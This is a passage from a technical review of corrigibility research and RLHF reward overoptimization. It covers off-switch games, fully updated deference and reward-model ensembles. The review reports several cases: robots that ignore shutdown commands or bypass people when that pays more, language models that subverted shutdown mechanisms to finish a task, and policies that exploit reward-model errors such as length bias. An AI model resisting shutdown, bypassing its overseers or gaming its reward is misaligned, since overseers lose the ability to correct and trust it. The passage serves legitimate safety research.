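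Asking also takes a person's time. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion. If c is the value of the time each question takes, the robot should ask only when Δ is greater than c. In the second row of the table, the robot shouldn't consult even a perfect judge if c is greater than 0.17.

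Freedman and Gleave also show that the result depends on the game ending after one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut off. The robot now knows that this action is bad but could still gain up to 99 from the other one, so its best policy is to ignore the command, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose the other action in the next. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut off". A rational person who still has some use for the robot will say "wait", so the robot can infer from "shut off" that nothing it could do is worthwhile.

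### The price of obedience

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures how much reward a robot loses by always obeying. In the paper's model, a person gives an order in each round, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the action, such as its speed and price. Only the person knows the weights, and the robot infers them from the orders.

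The rounds are independent and the person gives orders whatever the robot does, so the robot has no reason to experiment. Its best policy is to act on the posterior mean of the weights. On average, this is never worse than blind obedience, and the two policies are the same only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

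Uncertainty about the goal makes this robot obedient at first, but it obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one.

Milli and colleagues also found advantages in a simpler point estimate, the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable. A robot that uses it will follow the person's first order whenever a robot using any other estimate would. Its actions also stay the same if the designer misjudges how often the person makes mistakes, because this error scales all the estimated weights equally. The same error can change the actions of a robot that uses the posterior mean, so averaging can be less safe when it relies on a wrong assumption.

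### When the robot has ruled out the right goal

All these arguments for deference hold only if the robot gives some probability to the true reward. Suppose a coffee robot assumes that the value of a cup is its size multiplied by an unknown weight. A large cup is best if the weight is positive and a small one if it is negative, so a medium cup is never better than both. The robot will treat every order for a medium coffee as a mistake, however many it receives.

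In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out features the person cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A designer who is unsure which features matter to people should therefore include too many rather than too few.

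The robot can also test whether its model is missing features. It obeys its first ten orders without question and, for each one, calculates whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. With the most-probable-weights estimate, the calculation should nearly always show that it would have obeyed. If it often doesn't, the model is probably missing features and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

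In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs a game in which the robot is uncertain but still can't be corrected. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person says about θ can change the robot's choice.

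If θ is 1, the faulty robot causes a loss of 50. This happens in 5% of games, and no other game is worth more than 2, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the 2 or 54 it expects from ignoring the switch is also more than the 0 it expects from shutting down.

The result improves if the designer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action, then shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. This is worth 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situation where the command works. One possible fix is to credit the robot with the reward it expected from continuing when it shuts down. Carey shows that, with this fix, even a tiny reward for avoiding the shutdown switch can make the robot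 avoid it.

Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to disable the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

Conflicting evidence sometimes reveals that a model is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers an assistant that books flights for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually chosen cheap ones. One reward function, inferred from her words, subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour. Another, inferred from her choices, subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The table shows both rewards and their average for each of the four flights in the paper's example.

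| Flight | Score based on her words | Score based on her choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 |

If the assistant can't ask, the five-hour flight is the best choice on average. If it can ask Alice which reward is right, it will score −18 whichever one she names. That is 17 points better than the flight's average, so it should ask if the penalty for a question is less than 17 points.

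Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend also giving some probability to rewards between these two, since Alice's real preference may be a compromise. Multiplying the two sources' probabilities together, which would be the correct use of Bayes' rule if both models were right, can leave almost no probability on any reward. A wider distribution is less likely to exclude the true reward, but it gives the assistant less guidance.

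### Machines that have learned all they can

Even a machine with no programming errors may stop deferring, because it eventually finishes learning about what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine gathers evidence until more is not worth gathering. The mean-reward theorem then applies to the remaining uncertainty, and the machine acts as if the mean reward were the true one. If a person reaches for the switch at this stage, the machine learns nothing from it. A machine that foresees this stage may also resist shutdown earlier, so that it can finish learning and then act.

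Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose that in the example with +10 and −10, the robot could also disable the switch, run a test that reveals U but reduces utility by c, and act only if the result is good. Its expected utility would be 6 − c, compared with 6 − 10e for deferring, so it would bypass the person if c were less than 10e. If the person is wrong 10% of the time (e = 0.1), the robot would bypass them whenever the test reduces utility by less than 1.

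Uncertainty can also remain because people's behavior is ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes cases where every action that is best for one goal is also among the best for another. Suppose someone who wants tea has to boil water, while someone who wants a hot meal is equally likely to boil water or heat the oven. If both goals are equally likely, seeing the person boil water raises the probability of tea only to 2/3, even if the person never makes mistakes. A machine that acts without asking has to average over the goals that are still possible.

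Yudkowsky debated the problem with Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Russell gave three replies:

- The machine would become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true goal zero probability.
- If the prior excludes the true goal but includes one that gives people 99.9% of the possible value, people will still be much better off than without the machine.
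- Continuing to observe is itself an action that might do harm, for example if the machine is blocking a railway line. The machine should therefore ask permission to do that too, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine can stop accepting correction while still uncertain, once it expects no more evidence worth collecting. He also expects any learning rule people now know how to write down to end with a mean reward far from human values. If someone did find the right rule, the machine would be safe because its goal was right, but it still wouldn't let anyone change that goal.

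The post concludes that the main question is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Gleave makes a similar point in a comment on Freedman and Gleave's post. If a machine has learned someone's preferences perfectly, its refusal to defer may be acceptable. But a machine that is wrongly certain that someone loves vanilla ice cream may interpret their request for chocolate as reluctance to admit that they love vanilla.

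This makes fully updated deference largely a delayed version of Carey's problem. Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty can't protect people indefinitely, but whether the machine's final goal will be bad depends on his prediction about learning rules, which the post doesn't prove. Russell's third reply is weaker than it looks, because a machine that is nearly sure its observation is harmless has little to gain from asking a person who might wrongly refuse.

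### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In one of their examples, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows the type of code. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

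| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, which yields 1 on average. The assistant can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. It sometimes runs code that the user would have stopped, but this avoids refusals that the user would have regretted.

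Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer at no loss if the user knows everything the assistant knows. If the assistant can tell the user which type of code it has, the user can refuse both bad combinations. Always asking then yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2, better than running legacy code without asking.

Partial improvements in the user's information or in communication can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, when the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks, and the average value is 1. When the user sees the full number, always asking yields 7/6, but the best policy is to run one type of code without asking, which yields 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which allowing the assistant one extra message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

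In these examples, bypassing the person has the highest payoff. Doing so is a safety problem if the payoffs leave out something the person cares about. Garber and colleagues don't claim that their examples are typical or say how often such cases occur in practice.

### Options that a person can't rank

A person may also look unreliable because a question has no good answer. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually ask people to choose between two outputs without letting them say the two are incomparable. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick differently on different days. This inconsistency looks like irrationality to the machine, which weakens its reason to defer.

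For example, suppose someone chooses between two incomparable designs ten times and picks each of them five times. A robot that assumes one design is better will estimate an error rate of 50%. If it applies that rate to the earlier example, where deferring is worthwhile only if the error rate is below 40%, it will bypass the person. Benavoli and colleagues propose allowing for incomplete preferences, so that people can answer "I can't compare these". The problem would be smaller for a robot that estimated a separate error rate for each kind of question, so the argument is strongest against models with a single error rate.

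They also prove that a robot unsure of a fallible person's preferences has to represent that uncertainty explicitly to remain under supervision. The robot that treated its mean of 2 as certain illustrates why a single predicted score for each action isn't enough.

For shutdown commands, Benavoli and colleagues go further and propose that the robot first compare actions by whether they obey the command, and consider their value for the task only to break ties. If obeying were instead worth 100 points, the robot would disobey for a task worth 101. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though developers usually intend system prompts to take precedence over users' messages.

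A strict priority does not depend on the robot's uncertainty about its task, so it could still hold after the robot has finished learning. But the robot still has to recognize the command and the actions that would evade it. If the priority also applies to probabilities, the robot would give up any amount of useful work for the slightest reduction in the chance of disobeying.

### Keeping options open

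A person's correction is of little use if it comes after an irreversible step. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a robot shouldn't have to learn everything before it starts work, since nobody wants a household robot that can't bake a cake until it knows how to paint the walls. It should begin, and pause before actions that would rule out something people may turn out to want. They measure the impact of an action a in state s as:

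Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q_r(s, nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

Q_r(s, a) is the total reward the robot can still earn under reward function r if it takes action a and then does as well as it can. The formula compares this total with the total if the robot does nothing for one step, counts only losses, and averages them over the possible reward functions. The robot then chooses the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a), where λ sets how cautious it is.

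Suppose a robot must paint a room for an owner who wants either white or green, with equal odds. The finished room is worth 10 in the right color and 2 in the wrong one. Painting it white is worth 6 on average and has an impact of 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4. An earlier method penalizes the whole plan for its impact. With a penalty weight of λ = 2, the plan scores 6 − 8 = −2, so the robot never starts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when choosing each action. The robot first covers the furniture, which has no impact, then pauses before painting because it can still earn about 6 on average after a short wait.

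This rule doesn't consider whether anyone will answer, so the robot might wait forever. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, include the chance of an answer. They assume that the robot learns the true reward with probability p at each step, whatever it does. Until then, its best policy is the one that is optimal for this reward:

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

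V_R(s) is the most reward the robot could get from state s if it knew that R was the true reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by an extra factor of 1 − p. If p is 0, only the mean reward matters, as in the mean-reward theorem. As p rises, the robot puts more weight on reaching states from which it could pursue many different goals.

In the painting example, suppose a day's delay lowers the payoff by 1, and the owner names the color that day with probability p. If the owner doesn't, the robot paints the room white anyway. Waiting then has an expected payoff of 10p + 6(1 − p) − 1 = 5 + 4p, which is better than painting now if p is above 0.25.

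Turner and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps its own options open may prevent people from correcting it. They avoid this in their model by assuming that the correction arrives whatever the robot does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' formula has no such protection. It gives shutting down an impact of 10, because a robot that has shut down can't paint the room in either color, and gives painting the room white without asking an impact of 4. Shutting down gets the same 10 even if the owner could easily hire another painter.

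## Does a distribution over rewards stop a policy from exploiting its reward model?

A policy that averages over a distribution of rewards can still exploit errors in its reward model, because the average is a single reward function with errors. Pessimism about uncertain rewards helps more, but only if the distribution is wide where the reward model is wrong. Both points also apply to reward functions that people write by hand.

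### A written reward as evidence

Engineers often leave something out when they write a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written function as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. On a new map with lava, a robot that takes the function literally may drive through it.

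The method assumes that Alice probably chose a function that produces good behavior on her test maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k · V)

V is the average true reward of the behavior that the written function produces on those maps, and k measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward. Since the test maps have no lava, every possible value for lava fits Alice's choice equally well, so the posterior for lava is as wide as the prior.

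That width doesn't help a robot that plans with the mean reward. Suppose each step loses 1 point, and a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. A shortcut takes 6 steps and crosses two squares of lava, while a detour takes 10 steps. The mean value of lava is 0, so the shortcut scores −6 on average, the detour scores −10, and the robot drives into the lava. This follows from the mean-reward theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their appendix that averaging would ignore the uncertainty their method represents.

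Their robot instead plans for the worst reward function in a sample from the posterior. In the example, the shortcut scores −6 − 20 = −26, so the robot takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. With a better prior, the robot could avoid lava without planning for the worst case. If unfamiliar terrain is worth −10 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.4 and +10 with probability 0.1, its mean is −4. The shortcut then averages −14, so a robot that maximizes average reward also takes the detour.

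Worst-case planning also needs a baseline. Suppose one reward function gives option A 1 point more than option B, and another gives it 1 point less. If we set B to 0 under both functions, A's worst score is −1, and B wins. If we set A to 0 instead, A wins. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because shifting a function's scores by a constant changes every option's average by the same amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines and got the best results by comparing each plan with typical behavior on the training map.

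In simulations where lava covered 5% of the new maps, their robot entered it less often than a robot that took the reward literally. This was true even when their robot had no lava detector and received each square only as 50 raw numbers. It did worse when it relied on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

### How a policy exploits a reward model

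In RLHF, the reward function comes from people's comparisons of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual statistical model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

A lead of 1 point means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so the comparisons can't determine a zero point.

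The developers then train the language model, or policy, to maximize:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The policy that maximizes this objective is:

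π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

With β = 0.5, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by e², or about 7.4. Training therefore amplifies any answer that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this effect, using models from the GPT-3 generation. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the policy's score under the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

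They used two kinds of optimization. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed these curves, with constants a and b that depend on the method and the reward model:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, and drops below zero when the divergence passes 148.

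Larger reward models and more data made the decline less severe. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

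The optimizer's curse alone can't explain why the gold score falls. If the reward model's errors were independent of the true values and both were normally distributed, the gold score would rise less than the reward model's score, but it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher long after the extra length stops helping.

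The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference data, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### Why averaging leaves the problem in place

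Now suppose the developers have a posterior over reward functions with mean μ(x, y). The KL term doesn't contain the reward, so by the mean-reward theorem, averaging the whole objective over the posterior gives:

E[μ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the ordinary objective with the mean reward in place of r, so training on the average score of an ensemble is still certainty equivalent.

The mean can still be a better estimate than one model's score. If five models make independent errors of equal variance, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a fifth. But one badly wrong model can mislead the policy. Suppose four of five models score an answer 1 and the fifth scores it 20. The mean is 4.8, so this answer beats another that all five score 4. If the ensemble were an accurate posterior, the first answer would be the right choice, because it would have a one-in-five chance of being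 worth 20. In practice, a single very high score is more likely to be an error that the policy has found.

### Two ways to put uncertainty into the reward

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two other ways to turn a distribution over an answer's reward into a single score, which it calls the effective reward. One raises the scores of uncertain answers, and the other lowers them.

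The optimistic version comes from treating RLHF as Bayesian inference. It introduces an imaginary event, "this answer is optimal", and works as follows:

1. If an answer's reward is r, the event has probability exp(r/β). The rewards are shifted so that the highest possible one is 0, which keeps this probability at or below 1.
2. The reference policy serves as the prior over answers. If r is known, Bayes' rule gives π_ref · exp(r/β), which is the usual RLHF solution.
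3. If r is uncertain, the rules of probability require averaging the event's probability over r, which gives π_ref · E[exp(r/β)].
4. This is the RLHF solution for a reward of β · log E[exp(r/β)].

Step 3 averages exp(r/β) rather than r. Because the exponential function curves upward, high possible rewards count for more than low ones, and this effective reward is never below the mean. Marginalizing over the reward in this way therefore makes the policy favor answers whose rewards are uncertain. Developers who only want a high expected reward, less the KL penalty, have no reason to do this, and the mean is the correct reward for them to use.

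The pessimistic version imagines an adversary who replaces the distribution p over an answer's reward with a worse one, Q. The adversary wants a low average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from p, so the effective reward is the minimum over Q of:

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability toward low rewards. Writing out the definition of KL divergence turns the expression above into:

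β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

Only the first term depends on Q. It is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so the effective reward is −β · log E[exp(−r/β)], which is never above the mean reward. The same principle underlies Hansen and Sargent's planner, who distrusts the model and uses forecasts distorted toward bad outcomes.

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the two effective rewards are:

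μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β)

The table compares two answers for β = 0.5. The last column assumes that both were equally likely under the reference policy.

| Rule | Answer A (mean 2, σ = 1) | Answer B (mean 1.5, σ = 0.2) | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 to 1 for A |
| Optimistic | 3.0 | 1.54 | 18.5 to 1 for A |
| Pessimistic | 1.0 | 1.46 | 2.5 to 1 for B |

The posterior is the same in all three rows, so a distribution over rewards doesn't alone determine which answer the policy will favor. The designer also has to decide whether uncertainty should count for an answer, against it, or not at all.

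### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Before this derivation, researchers had used three rules to combine the scores of an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, define them for k models with scores R₁ to R_k:

- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Worst case: the lowest score.
- Variance penalty: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

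Hahami and colleagues show that the pessimistic formula includes all three. As β grows, the adversary has to stay close to p, and the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If the rewards are normally distributed, the formula is exactly the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

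| β | Exact pessimistic score | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.8 |

For β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a score far below −1, the lowest score any model gave. The penalty also counts unusually high scores against an answer. If eight models score an answer 2 and the other two score it 5, the penalty for β = 0.5 reduces its score to 1.16. A plain answer that all ten models score 2 would then win, although no model scores it higher than the first answer. The exact formula gives the first answer 2.11, so it still wins.

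Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. But even the variance is hard to estimate from a few models. With five models and normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimate is about 71% of the true variance.

They also propose λ = 1/(2β) as a default, so that developers don't have to tune λ separately. This assumes that the adversary's penalty should have the same β as the policy's KL penalty, a simplification they acknowledge may not hold. The default can be far from what has worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in their main reinforcement-learning runs, which would make the default λ 50, but they report results with λ = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for poor estimates of uncertainty. Their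 paper is theoretical and doesn't test the default.

### How well ensembles work

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setting like Gao's. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences stood in for the human. They trained five smaller reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators commonly disagree at about that rate.

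In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The improvement with clean labels was similar for all three rules, including the plain mean, so it seems to come from a better estimate rather than from pessimism. Pessimism mattered with noisy labels, where the gold score began to fall under heavy optimization with the mean rule but not with the other two.

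Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, this took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that training on the mean pushed the policy toward answers on which the models disagreed.

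The wrong labels in these experiments were random, which favored ensembles. People's mistakes often follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, and every model trained on their labels can learn that pattern.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task was writing summaries consistent with a source text. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and trained five reward models from each, giving 25 reward models for every task and model size.

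The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On the Reddit task, accuracy at the largest size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, and they also overrated each other's choices. Accuracy on ordinary test data therefore doesn't show how differently two reward models will behave when a policy optimizes against them.

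The researchers then built ensembles of five. On the Reddit task, they measured how often the best-of-n answer beat one from the reference policy, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Both ensembles in the table used the plain mean, which was usually the best rule or close to it. The worst-case rule generally did worse than the others. Pessimistic rules did slightly better on the Reddit task, but only with smaller reward models. So in these experiments, making the models differ more from one another helped more than adding pessimism.

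People's comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so each reward model can add its own constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt. These constants don't affect how the answers rank by mean score, but they can change which answer has the best worst-case score. This is another form of the baseline problem in inverse reward design. To make scores comparable across models, Eisenstein and colleagues trained each model to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair of answers close to zero.

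### When every model makes the same mistake

Ensembles didn't prevent several kinds of exploitation in the same experiments. In the preference data for the helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, or against any of three of its five members, the policy wrote about half of its answers as lists. On the Reddit task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. On the third task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contradict the source.

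A simple model shows why combining the scores differently can't fix this. Suppose model i's score is:

Rᵢ = r + s + eᵢ

Here r is the true reward, s is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is model i's own error. Averaging the scores of many models removes most of the eᵢ but none of s. The variance of the scores measures only the eᵢ. If an answer's true reward is 1 and all five models score it 3, the mean and lowest scores are both 3 and the variance is 0. The optimistic and pessimistic formulas also give 3 for any β.

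An ensemble leaves out the uncertainty about s because its members learn from the same data in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization moves the policy into that region. They recommend methods whose uncertainty estimates grow with distance from the preference data. Like inverse reward design, such methods would have the drawback of discouraging unusual but good answers.

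Gleave and Irving had earlier studied reward-model ensembles in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), to choose which comparisons people should label next. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the results were negative, and Gleave and Irving suspected the reason was that all the models started from the same pretrained model. The gap between 87.3% and 90% in the table supports that explanation, but the lists and longer summaries show that different pretraining seeds aren't enough. Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the seed, so they didn't test whether models with different designs or different preference data would share fewer errors.

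The model used to judge the policy can share the ensemble's errors too. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as the judge, but it was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they used a separate language model instead, they found more overoptimization in the reinforcement-learning runs. A developer who checks a policy with another reward model trained on the same data may therefore miss some overoptimization.

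### Changing the policy less where the reward is uncertain

Another approach keeps the reward scores unchanged and makes the KL penalty depend on uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) multiply the penalty for each answer by the variance of its reward, σ². The policy can then move freely toward answers whose rewards have low variance, but has to stay close to the reference policy on the others.

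This helps only if some rewards are much more certain than others. In a simulation with 1,000 rewards, the method reduced the standard deviation of the policy's true return from 0.13 to 0.04 when the variances ranged from 3 to 100. When they ranged from 70 to 100, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) tested the method on language models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. For the small model GPT-2, they used an ensemble of ten reward models to train 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the new one, then scored the policies with a separate, larger reward model. The share of policies that did no better than the reference fell from 29% with the ordinary penalty to 5% with the new one. The average score rose from 0.31 to 0.34, a difference well within chance. So the method made results more reliable without making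 them better on average. Staying closer to the reference everywhere doesn't explain the greater reliability, because it would also have reduced the average gain.

The same paper reports six more comparisons, in which the risk also fell, by 5 to 29 percentage points. These are weaker evidence because of how the rewards were defined. A language model gave a range of scores for each answer, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the "true" reward was the middle of the range. This guaranteed that the variance was exactly right and that the errors averaged to zero and were independent, which ruled out shared errors.

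Banerjee and colleagues also state that the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(R/(βσ²)), where R is the estimated reward and σ² is its variance. This can't be right when the variance differs between responses, because subtracting the same number from every reward would change the policy, even though such a shift has no meaning for preference data. The full solution replaces R with R − c, where c depends on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which trained on the penalized objective directly.

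### Better reward models and new labels

If all the models share an error, it may be more useful to correct the reward model than to measure its uncertainty. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* with a Bayesian reward model called BNRM. It describes each answer by a list of non-negative features and calculates the reward as their weighted sum. Both the features and the weights have probability distributions, with priors that push most of them toward zero. The aim is to make the model drop features, such as length, that only happen to accompany good answers.

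With 40,000 training examples and a 2-billion-parameter base model, BNRM predicted 74.2% of new preferences correctly, compared with 68.8% for a standard reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.123 for BNRM and 0.488 for the standard model. This is direct evidence that BNRM reduced length bias, an error that the members of an ensemble could easily share.

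The evidence about the resulting policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two language models with BNRM and report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over eight benchmarks, but their individual benchmark scores give average gains of only about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the larger gain comes from two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original model 31% of the time, which suggests a real but modest improvement. These policy tests didn't include an ensemble, so they don't show whether BNRM controls overoptimization better than an ensemble.

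Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. If people dislike the lists that the policy has started to write, the new comparisons will reveal this even when every old reward model agrees that lists are good. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If the policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final gold score is:

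d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 10, a single round ends with a gold score of 0.8, well past its peak. Four rounds would end with 6.3. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly expect that asking the designer follow-up questions would be more useful than worst-case planning alone. From the designer's answers, the robot could learn whether to avoid lava and that it should not avoid gold.

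New labels help only if they reflect what people want. The gold model's labels were correct by definition in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who note that real labelers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match their intentions. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More of these mistaken labels would make the reward model more certain of the wrong goal.

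## What happens when the model of the human is taken as true?

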